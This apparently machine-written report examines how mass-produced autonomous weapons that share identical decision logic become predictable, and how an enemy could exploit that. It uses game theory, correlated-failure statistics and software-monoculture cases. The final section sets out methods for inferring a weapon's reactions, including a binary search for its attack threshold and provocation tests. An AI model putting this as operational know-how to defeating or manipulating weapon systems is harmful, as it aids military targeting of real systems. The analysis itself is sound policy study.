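# Predictability of mass-produced autonomous weapons and how an enemy can exploit identical decision logic

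## Why would thousands of autonomous weapons react in the same way?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its decision logic, which machine learning researchers call a policy, determines how it responds to what it senses. This logic can be a list of rules that engineers wrote or a model that they trained on examples. Manufacturers produce the logic once and then copy it, so ten thousand drones from one production run can all have the same reactions. Weapons that share decision logic make up a uniform fleet.

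Uniform fleets worry military analysts because knowledge about one weapon carries over to the rest. An enemy who learns how one drone reacts to a sight, signal or manoeuvre has probably learned how they all react, and can use that knowledge again. The danger depends on how alike the copies are and how much the weapons decide for themselves.

### Levels of human control

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely conflate the narrower categories. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that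 an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Under the directive, one particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. So a missile that steers itself into the tank a soldier picked is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering, while a much simpler machine that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

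Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) classifies autonomous systems by how far a human can still intervene. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless a supervisor halts it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can see what it is doing and intervene in time, and Scharre's everyday example is a thermostat in an empty house. The levels differ in how long a wrong reaction can continue before a person corrects it. In a uniform fleet, the level therefore determines whether a thousand identical misjudgements face any human check.

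These labels apply better to missions than to machines. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission.

### From one image to one action

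A hypothetical drone hunts armoured vehicles with a camera. Each camera frame reaches the onboard computer as a grid of numbers. A neural network combines those numbers with its weights, the numerical settings fixed during training, and produces a score for how much a patch of the frame resembles an armoured vehicle. Other software compares the score with a threshold, checks any other conditions the designers set, such as whether the object is inside the permitted area or is the closest candidate, and either selects a target or doesn't. Guidance software then converts the target's position in the frame into motor commands. The cycle repeats when a new frame arrives a fraction of a second later.

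The drone's action is f(x, s; θ), where x is the sensor input, s is the drone's internal state, such as its speed and data stored from earlier frames, and θ stands for the weights, thresholds and other fixed settings. Every copy has the same f and θ, so two copies given the same x and s will do the same thing, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors and any randomness the designers added on purpose.

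Two drones in the air never receive exactly the same input, but these differences change few decisions unless the average score is close to the threshold for attacking. Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones has a threshold of 0.60, and sensor noise shifts each drone's score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the drones observe an object whose average score is 0.62, about 655 attack and 345 hold off. If the average score is 0.75, only one or two hold off.

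Noise therefore makes identical drones react differently only near a decision boundary. An exploit is an input or manoeuvre that *reliably* draws a reaction useful to the enemy, so it is not a borderline case, and ordinary noise should do little against it. The example also understates how uniformly the fleet would react, because it treats each drone's noise as independent, whereas drones that fly through the same fog will tend to make the same errors.

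### What makes the copies alike, and what makes them differ

Thousands of autonomous weapons would react in the same way mainly because they run copies of the same model, and so share its flaws. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A gap like that in the training data affects every drone with the same weights. Scharre concluded in 2016 that when other weapons of the same type replicate a failure, large numbers of them could fail simultaneously.

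Sharing a supplier also makes weapons more alike, though how much depends on what the supplier provides. Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely fielded chips for running AI aboard drones, according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, and US adversaries in China and Russia use them too. Weapons with the same chip can still have different decision logic, but they face similar limits on memory and power. GovAI expects small mass-produced drones to carry more limited models than large, expensive ones. Weapons are much more alike when their buyers get the chip, the software and the trained model as one package from the same supplier.

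Certification also discourages variation between weapons. Under the Department of Defense's rules, a previously approved autonomous weapon whose algorithms change substantially enough to fall outside that approval needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Further changes after initial operational testing must also be tested to make sure that critical safety features still work. Each variant therefore takes extra time and money, which gives a programme manager a good reason to field one configuration and leave it unchanged. Certification does not freeze the software completely, however. The same rules require proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour, allow waivers for urgent military need, and exempt semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review.

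However, differences in position, condition and software can make copies of the same weapon react differently. A drone at the back of a group sees a vehicle from a different angle than one at the front. Lenses get dirty, and a damaged motor changes how a drone turns. Some units will have missed the last software update, which leaves two or three groups in the fleet, each still running identical software.

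Learning after deployment could in principle create more variety. If each weapon kept adjusting its own weights in response to what it encountered, the copies would gradually diverge. But if the manufacturer pools everyone's data, retrains one model and sends it to the whole fleet, the weapons are as alike as before. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn of drift, a decline in performance over time after deployment, but drift does not necessarily make the weapons differ from one another. A model with frozen weights can drift simply because the battlefield has changed, and in that case every copy drifts together.

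### Written rules and trained models

Older autonomous weapons mostly follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues class it among the historical systems that have simple tracking functions and behave predictably. An engineer can read these rules and work out what the weapon will do in each case.

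A trained model contains no line that describes what a tank looks like, so its makers learn how it reacts mainly by testing it, and they can't test everything. The model may be brittle, which means that its performance drops sharply when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

A trained network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same picture even if its makers find it opaque, so its opacity doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. Replacing rules with a trained model makes the weapons harder for their owner to predict without making their responses less repetitive, which seems a bad choice for anyone worried about an observant enemy.

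### Three meanings of "predictable"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "predictable", which can mean that a weapon's user can foresee what it will do, that the enemy can, or that the weapon does the same thing every time.

Policy writing and legal debates usually consider predictability from the user's point of view. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as the idea that AI "should do what we expect it to do". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the predictability of a single system as how far one can anticipate an outcome in a specific context of use. This description applies equally well to an enemy, who also tries to anticipate the outcome but wants a different one.

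Engineers call a system deterministic if it does the same thing every time. *Predictability*, an essay on real-time computing, criticizes the field's treatment of "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms, and ranks determinism as the highest degree of predictability. That ranking makes sense for someone who knows the mechanism and can calculate what comes next. It can mislead for a trained model, which may behave identically every time without anyone knowing beforehand what it will do.

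The three properties come apart quite easily:

- Before anyone has tried the forest-trained model in a desert, its desert mistakes are perfectly repeatable and neither side foresees them.
- If the enemy then notices the mistakes first, the enemy can foresee the weapon's behaviour better than its owner can.
- On the first day of a new weapon's service the position may well be the reverse, since the owner has months of test results and the enemy has never seen the thing fly.
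- A drone that picks at random among three approved routes doesn't repeat itself, yet its owner can foresee that it will stay on one of the three.

Copying software only makes the weapons repeat the same reaction. The enemy still has to find out what that reaction is, but in a uniform fleet it can use what it learns against every weapon that shares the reaction.

### How many weapons share a package today

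In 2016, Scharre could fairly write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Shared autonomy packages now ship in the tens of thousands. The clearest figures come from Auterion, which sells drone hardware and software together. In July 2025 it announced a $50 million Pentagon-funded contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI "strike kits", or roughly $1,500 each. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that the company had previously shipped thousands and that the new order would raise its support more than tenfold (Defence Industry Europe, *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*). The kits were due by the end of 2025 (Katsimon, 2025, *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*).

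In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering a later, larger order of 50,000 Shrike drones, all with Auterion's Skynode S package, according to a company representative cited in Rozouvan's *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (2026). Auterion told Janes in February 2026 that it and its Ukrainian joint-venture partner, Airlogix, planned to build more than 5,000 medium-range AI-guided drones a year. Production had started in Germany by September, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026).

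The kits and the Shrikes together come to 83,000 weapons built around one company's technology. That is an upper bound on the size of any uniform fleet among them, since the kits may run different software releases and sit on different airframes. They are also a modest share of the drones Ukraine uses. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones and uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000, but high output alone isn't evidence that the drones share software or decision logic.

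The weapons in the big orders decide rather little for themselves so far. The operator of a Shrike designates a target through the onboard camera; the drone then locks on and flies itself into the target, even if jamming has cut the radio link. By the Pentagon's definitions, that makes it semi-autonomous. Shrikes share a way of following a target, but a person chooses the target. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides to attack. Ground robots are at a similar stage. The Ukrainian firm TENCORE is moving towards mass production of its AI KIT module, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). Soldiers have now tried the module in combat, but it automates only navigation.

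A few systems go further. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself, relying on a map that a human had drawn. Russia's V2U drone is the most advanced case in the CSIS paper. The paper is not entirely consistent, stating both that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but it may be applying two standards. Its end-to-end standard requires a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets without further intervention, so a drone could meet it while falling well short of the end-to-end standard.

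Drones with nothing in common internally could also react alike if the same program chose their targets. Ukraine connects its 400 types of drones through one battlefield management system, called Delta, and CSIS expects software of this kind eventually to make decisions from detecting a target through to choosing the weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software in its own right.

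## Why is a predictable weapon easier to beat, and what do identical copies add?

Game theory can measure what an enemy gains from knowing how a weapon will react. It analyzes decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other does. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) builds a game from the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs. A game with one weapon and one defender is enough to show why predictability is a disadvantage.

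### A game with two routes

A hypothetical weapon can reach its target by route A or route B. The defender has one air-defence battery and has to place it on one route without seeing which way the weapon will go. The weapon's chance of getting through depends on both choices:

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon takes A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weapon takes B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Route A is superb when nobody guards it and dreadful when somebody does. On route B the battery makes much less difference.

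If the software always picks A, a defender who learns this will guard A, and the weapon will get through only 20% of the time. Guarding A is the defender's best response, meaning the action that works best against a known strategy. If the software always picks B, the best response is to guard B, and the weapon will get through 40% of the time.

The designers can do better with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose the weapon takes A with probability p. Its chance of getting through is then:

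- 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p if the defender guards A
- 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p if the defender guards B

A defender who knows p will guard whichever target gives the weapon the lower chance of success. Raising p makes guarding A more effective and guarding B less effective, so the weapon's guaranteed chance is highest where the two expressions are equal, at p = 2/9, when both are about 0.51. Knowing that p is 2/9 doesn't help the defender as long as each individual draw stays secret.

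The exact probabilities matter. If the weapon splits its flights evenly, the defender can guard A and hold the weapon's chance of success to 0.4, no better than if it always took B. The weapon should mostly avoid A, even though A has the highest number in the table, because a sensible defender would most like to put the battery there. A battery on A cuts the weapon's chance by 0.7, against 0.2 on B. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports a similar pattern in the board game Diplomacy, where the AI players were hardest to exploit at an intermediate level of randomness.

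The defender can mix too. By guarding A with probability 5/9, the defender holds the weapon to the same 0.51 whichever route it takes. So 0.51 is both the most the weapon's side can guarantee itself and the least the defender can hold it to. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are always equal when two players have a finite number of actions and one side's gain is the other's loss. This is the minimax theorem, and the shared number is called the value of the game.

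Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, describes a real wartime choice of this kind from early 1943. American radio intercepts revealed a Japanese invasion fleet's starting point, destination and date, but not whether it would pass north or south of New Britain. The Japanese had too few escorts to split the fleet, so they had to choose one side. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing* condenses a 1953 paper for the US Navy in which one player divides ships and escorts among several routes and the other divides submarines.

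*Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) compared von Neumann's theory with American doctrine, which told commanders to choose the course with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy could do. Haywood called the doctrine conservative. In the route game, a commander who considers only the worst case for each route would always choose B and get 0.4 when 0.51 was available.

However, predictability is a weakness only when the weapon's best action depends on what the enemy does. Suppose the weapon's chance on an unguarded route A were 0.35 instead of 0.9. Route B would then be better than A wherever the defender put the battery, so the weapon should always take B, and no mixture of the two routes would guarantee more than 0.4. The defender could work this out from the table and would gain nothing more by watching the weapon fly.

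### What the enemy's knowledge is worth

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, compared with the best guaranteed result, once the opponent plays a best response. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formal version for two-player games of pure conflict: the opponent's best-response payoff minus what the opponent would get if both sides played optimally. In the original route game the figures are:

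| Weapon's strategy | Chance if the defender flips a coin | Chance once the defender has learned the strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Even split | 0.525 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| A with probability 2/9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

Always taking A is the best of the four strategies against a defender who is guessing. The 2/9 mixture does about four percentage points worse against that defender, but it is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the defender has learned the weapon's pattern. That condition is easy to meet when a weapon flies thousands of missions in view of the people it is attacking.

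An owner can easily miss this problem in testing. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle players, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but can be exploited themselves. A weapon that always chose A would do very well on a test range where the battery was at B.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) illustrates this with two chess programs, one that plays strongly but loses to a single clever line of play and one that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a chess program can be, although the first is obviously better. The paper therefore proposes also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can win.

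Fixed decision logic reduces that effort. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, points out that freezing one player's strategy turns the game into a much simpler learning problem, which a small neural network can handle. The learner only has to find out which of its own actions work, because its opponent no longer adapts.

The enemy can lose this advantage, because a defender who always guards A has become predictable too. A weapon that switched to B would get through 60% of the time. But a fleet with fixed logic will keep flying into the battery at A until somebody notices the losses, works out the reason and changes the software.

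### A thousand copies

Suppose an enemy thinks up a trick, such as a decoy or an odd manoeuvre, that has a 2% chance of working on any given weapon design. If the owner has 1,000 weapons, each with its own independent design, the trick would beat 20 of them on average. If all 1,000 are identical copies, the average is still 20, but the trick has a 2% chance of beating every weapon and a 98% chance of beating none.

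Only the spread of losses changes. With independent designs, the standard deviation of the number lost is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4. With copies, it is 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 140. The owner of the independent designs would lose 40 or more weapons less than once in 10,000 attempts, while the owner of the copies would lose all 1,000 once in 50. When many units fail at once from a shared cause, it is called correlated failure.

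Most real fleets would fall between the two. If n is the number of weapons, p is the chance that the trick beats any one of them, and ρ is the correlation between two weapons' failures, the variance of the number lost is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, even a weak correlation has a large effect on a big fleet. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 4 weapons to about 44.

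Buying more identical weapons doesn't remove the risk of large losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically that when a fleet of AI agents shares one underlying model, the worst losses can't fall below a certain floor, however large the fleet grows. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve system and write about banks, not drones, but the statistics don't depend on what the agents do. Their numbers are illustrative, as are the ones here, so the result shows how the risk behaves as a fleet grows but not how large it is.

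Correlated failures can help the owner when a mission needs nearly every weapon to work. If at least 990 of the 1,000 weapons must resist the trick, identical copies succeed 98% of the time and independent designs only about 1% of the time, because independent designs nearly always lose more than ten. But people who buy cheap drones by the thousand generally expect to lose some. Their plans still work if they lose 20 or 40 but fail if they lose all 1,000, so the wider range of outcomes with identical copies is worse for them.

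The figure of 4 makes the independent designs look better than they are, because separately built systems rarely fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI-written software, explains why. The chance that two systems both fail on the same input is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if some inputs are hard for both systems.

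Suppose one trick in ten has an 11% chance of beating any given design, and the other nine each have a 1% chance. The average is still 2%, but a randomly chosen trick now beats both of two given designs 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.04% if the outcomes were independent. Among 1,000 separate designs, the standard deviation of the number beaten is about 30. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

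Identical copies also weaken any safeguard that depends on a second opinion. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that when AI agents share a base model, their agreement can look like reliable confirmation when they are all making the same mistake. Suppose three drones must all identify a target before any attacks. If each is wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are wrong together 8 times in a million. If they are copies with much the same view of the target, they are wrong together close to 2% of the time.

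### What it costs to find a trick

An enemy can keep trying new tricks even if each has only a 2% chance of working. After 50 tries, the probability that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and after 149 it passes 95%. This assumes that the tricks are independent and equally likely to work. The probability would be lower if they were all variations on one bad decoy, and higher if the enemy learned something from each failure.

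A trick that defeats one weapon will also defeat every identical copy. If the enemy faced 1,000 independent designs instead, trying the same 50 tricks on each would take 50,000 tests and reveal a weakness in about 636 of them. The enemy would still have to recognise which design was approaching to use the right trick.

Identical copies lower the enemy's cost of beating each weapon because one search can yield a trick that works on all of them. If each test costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of success, finding a trick takes 50 tests on average and costs $5 million. That is $5 million per weapon if the trick beats a single one-off weapon, $5,000 if it beats 1,000 copies, and $100 if it beats 50,000, the size of the Shrike order. Operators choose the Shrike's targets, so one trick would not necessarily defeat them all, but the order shows how widely the cost of a search could be spread.

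By the same arithmetic, a small fleet of cheap weapons may not be worth an enemy's search. If each weapon costs $1,500, roughly what the Pentagon paid for each of Auterion's strike kits, an enemy that spends $5 million on the search would have to defeat more than 3,300 of them to destroy as much value as it spent. This comparison understates the enemy's incentive, because the purpose of defeating a drone is to protect its target, and a tank or a power station costs far more than $1,500.

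Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that the risk of a cyberattack grows with the fleet when the attacker's gain is proportional to the fleet's size but the cost of the attack isn't. They also distinguish attacks from accidents such as a bad update, which come at arbitrary times, because an attacker chooses when to strike. An enemy who finds a trick in March can save it for an offensive in June, so the 2% per trick is a poor guide to how much damage the trick would do.

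Weapons from separate manufacturers may also share weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, so many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and have the same security vulnerabilities.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much models' weaknesses overlap by counting how many different attacks it takes to compromise a whole collection of them. A single attack can compromise every exact copy of a vulnerable model. When they tested collections of programs that recognise handwritten digits, the most varied collection took noticeably more attacks to compromise than the others.

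They then trained eight language models from five developers on the outputs of one other model, DeepSeek-R1. The average number of attacks needed to compromise all eight fell from 5.4 to 4.1. In a separate group of ten small models, the same training cut the collective measure by 15% but the models' individual robustness by only 5.3%, so a buyer who tested each model alone would have missed most of the change. The attackers in these experiments could inspect the models' inner workings, which an enemy on a battlefield usually can't do, so the study is better evidence that weaknesses overlap than that an enemy could find them.

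### Aggregate damage potential

Scharre warned in 2016 that identical weapons could all fail at once. To gauge the possible damage, he defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do while malfunctioning, before a person can correct it. This depends on what it is armed with, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, its range, and how long the correction takes. He argues that militaries must also take into account the aggregate damage potential, which is the total for all weapons of that type operating at one time.

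He compares anti-radar weapons to show how much the first quantity can vary. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has already chosen, while the Harpy can spend over two and a half hours searching for a target. If the same faulty software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be far more likely to find a wrong target, though it could still hit only one. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

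Counting the whole fleet can reverse a ranking based on single weapons. Scharre contrasts a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a quadcopter armed with a pistol, and the bomber is clearly more dangerous. But 10,000 small drones with four-pound charges also carry 40,000 pounds in total. If they share a flaw and are all in the air, together they could do damage on the bomber's scale, even though someone reviewing the safety of a single drone might find little to worry about.

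The harm a shared flaw can do depends on how many drones are operating at one time. A flaw in 10,000 drones can do little harm if 9,900 are in a warehouse, and a commander can limit the damage by launching 100 and checking the results before launching more. Scharre makes a similar point about the Harpy: an operator can stop sending more but may be unable to recall those already flying. The protection of launching in small batches is lost in a mass attack, which is one of the main reasons to buy thousands of drones.

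Scharre treats deliberate manipulation as one possible trigger of mass failure. He calls it behavioural hacking when an enemy exploits a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into its software. He argues that identical systems can also fail together without an enemy, and his clearest military example is an accident. Eight piloted F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computers shut down. Testing had missed the problem, and every aircraft met the same condition on the same flight. Scharre also thinks human variety protects against mass failure, since thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

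The argument is persuasive as a warning, but it rests on reasoning and analogy. Scharre does not estimate how often a flaw in one weapon would be triggered in the others, which depends on whether they meet the same input.

### Identical software on millions of computers

Computer security specialists debated this earlier. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. If most computers run the same software, a situation called software monoculture, an attack that works on one will work on most of them, much as one disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop.

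As with software, an attacker who finds a flaw in one weapon can use it against every identical copy without repeating the work. But a computer worm can copy itself from machine to machine across the internet, whereas a decoy has to be in front of each drone's camera. An enemy who relies on visual tricks therefore has to spend money or effort on each use, although a radio signal could reach many weapons at once. Hackers can also practice more easily, because they can buy the same software as their victims and attack it at home for as long as they like.

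The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows how suddenly a shared flaw can take effect. CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature released that February defined 21 input fields, but the code that ran it supplied only 20. Neither the tests nor the early updates required the software to check the 21st field, so the mismatch caused no trouble for months. The July update did require that check, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

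Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the faulty update was live for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the updated file and were not affected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

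Several features of the outage would carry over to a uniform fleet. Every copy had the same flaw, and the tests missed it because they all used the same setting, which hid it. A weapon tested only in good weather or against one kind of decoy could have a similar gap. CrowdStrike also released the update without a staged rollout, which would have exposed the flaw in the first few crashes, before the update reached everyone else. The company has since introduced staged rollouts.

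But the CrowdStrike outage was an accident that arrived through the company's own update system. An enemy who exploits a weapon's reactions supplies the trigger from outside and needs no access to the software. The crash also worked the same way on every vulnerable machine, while a drone's camera captures a slightly different picture each time. And about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online within ten days, whereas a drone that has flown into the wrong target can't be recovered. The outage is good evidence that testing can miss a flaw in millions of copies, but it doesn't help much in judging how easily an enemy could find one.

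*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that programs from different organisations may become even more alike if the same few AI systems write them. It also suggests that telling those systems to vary their work might be enough to reverse the effect.

### The same algorithm at every firm

Economists and philosophers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The best-known result about it holds even without an enemy or an unexpected shock. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm available to both.

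They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the algorithm yet hire worse people overall than if both had used their recruiters. This happens because the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's runner-up if it shares the algorithm, whereas making its own ranking would bring a fresh judgement. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is on average better than the runner-up.

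Drones that divide up targets face a similar problem. If one copy overlooks a camouflaged launcher, a second copy searching the same area will probably overlook it too, but a somewhat less accurate drone with different software might find it. The best model for a single drone may therefore not be the best one to install on all of them, even when the enemy isn't trying to exploit their predictability.

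The hiring result doesn't fully apply to weapons, however. The firms choose selfishly, whereas a military can order some units to use different software. Under the theorem, the loss also occurs at some level of accuracy, not at every level, and a nearly perfect shared algorithm would beat the recruiters. Most importantly, nobody in the model is trying to fool the algorithm, as an enemy would.

Later work is less critical of monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten go without a job however the firms choose.

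Hedden and Raghavan are also unconvinced that a single algorithm is necessarily easier to game. In an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, gaming works best when there is only one evaluation to aim at, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that a candidate could just as well pick one firm out of many and game its algorithm. They add that a shared algorithm can make faults easier to detect and remove. This is an advantage for weapons too, since an owner who finds a flaw in a uniform fleet can fix every copy with one correction.

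Their defence against the charge of exclusion does not hold for weapons because, as they note, it assumes a fixed number of jobs. If each firm instead hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would be more likely to find work when the firms used different algorithms. The hypothetical drone also uses a fixed threshold, attacking whatever scores above 0.60, but an enemy tank crew wants to be rejected. In a uniform fleet, a disguise that brings the tank's score well below 0.60 for one drone does so for all of them. If the drones had different models, the disguise would have to work against every model.

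## How could an enemy learn the weapons' reactions?

An enemy can watch the weapons fight, provoke them and record what they do, examine captured ones, or steal their software and training data. In the earlier example, finding a trick by trial and error cost $5 million on average. An enemy who knows roughly how the weapons react can skip most of the tricks that would fail and spend much less.

### Watching the weapons in use

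An enemy can watch the weapons in combat without having access to one. This shows what they attack, from which direction, and what they do when a vehicle drives into smoke. In terms of the function f(x, s; θ), the enemy sees the action and can guess at x, the input that reached the weapon's computer, but not at the internal state s or the settings θ.

Some reactions are also hard to observe. A drone that examined a truck and rejected it as a target looks much like one that never detected the truck, and the people with the best view of a successful attack are often its victims. If an operator picked the target, as with the Shrike, the observer may be learning the operator's habits instead of how the software behaves.

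If a fleet's drones take route A with an unknown probability p, an enemy that wants to estimate p to within 10 percentage points 95% of the time must observe about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10² flights. This number is largest when p is 0.5, where it comes to 96. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples it to 384. If all the drones share the same decision logic, the enemy can observe 96 different drones once each, whereas a fleet of 1,000 independent designs would require 96 flights of every design.

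The enemy often needs less precision than that. In the route game, the defender should guard A whenever p is above 2/9. If the fleet splits its flights evenly, the margin of error after 13 flights is about 27 points, already less than the 28-point gap between an even split and 2/9.

But the figure of 96 holds only if the observations are perfect and independent and the fleet doesn't change. If spotters report the wrong route 10% of the time, a fleet that takes route A on 90% of its flights will appear to take it on 82%, however many flights they watch. A defender who knows the error rate can correct for it, but must then watch about 150 flights. Drones in the same raid may also make similar choices because they share orders or weather. With raids of ten and a correlation of 0.3 between the drones' choices, the number of flights needed rises from 96 to about 355.

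Hidden internal states can mislead an enemy more. Suppose the drones take A 90% of the time when their batteries are full and 10% of the time when they are low, and half the flights are of each kind. An enemy who can't see the battery level will observe an even split and may conclude that the fleet chooses at random, although battery level correctly predicts 90% of choices. If the enemy can tell the two states apart, it needs 96 flights in each. If one state occurs on only 5% of flights, observing 96 such flights takes about 1,920 flights in total.

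The time needed to collect observations also matters, because a new season, a new kind of target or a software change can make old observations misleading. Observing 96 flights at four a day takes 24 days. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard (2017) warns that long deployments give an enemy more time to find and use a flaw undetected, particularly when the weapon is out of radio contact.

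### Provoking a reaction

An enemy who can choose what the weapon encounters learns much faster than one who can only watch. Suppose a drone reacts to any object above a certain size, and the threshold is one of 1,000 possible values. The enemy presents an object in the middle of the range, uses the drone's reaction to rule out half of the values, and repeats the test on the remaining half. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten trials are enough to find the threshold. Seven trials narrow it to about eight values, while an enemy who watches the drone encounter objects of random size needs about 200 sightings to narrow it to ten.

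Noise makes this search less reliable. If each trial has a 10% chance of a wrong result, all ten results are right only 35% of the time. Repeating every trial five times and taking the majority raises this to about 92%, but requires 50 trials. In practice, most errors would occur near the threshold, so the last few steps would need the most repetition. The enemy can usually skip them, since five accurate trials already narrow 1,000 values to about 31 and an exploit doesn't rely on borderline cases.

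The search is also reliable only if the threshold is constant. If the threshold varies with the drone's speed or with what the drone detected a minute earlier, trials on different flights may give conflicting results, and the enemy may settle on a value that was never correct.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) describes a mathematical method for learning the goal of a radar that adjusts itself to whatever it is tracking. An opponent manoeuvres to provoke the radar and infers its goal from how it responds. The method comes from economics, where a similar test checks whether a shopper's purchases at changing prices fit any consistent set of preferences.

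Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, describe the test. The opponent's k-th manoeuvre, α_k, plays the part of the prices, and the radar's response, β_k, plays the part of the shopping basket. The responses fit some goal if there are positive numbers u_k and λ_k such that, for every pair of manoeuvres s and t:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t α_t · (β_s − β_t)

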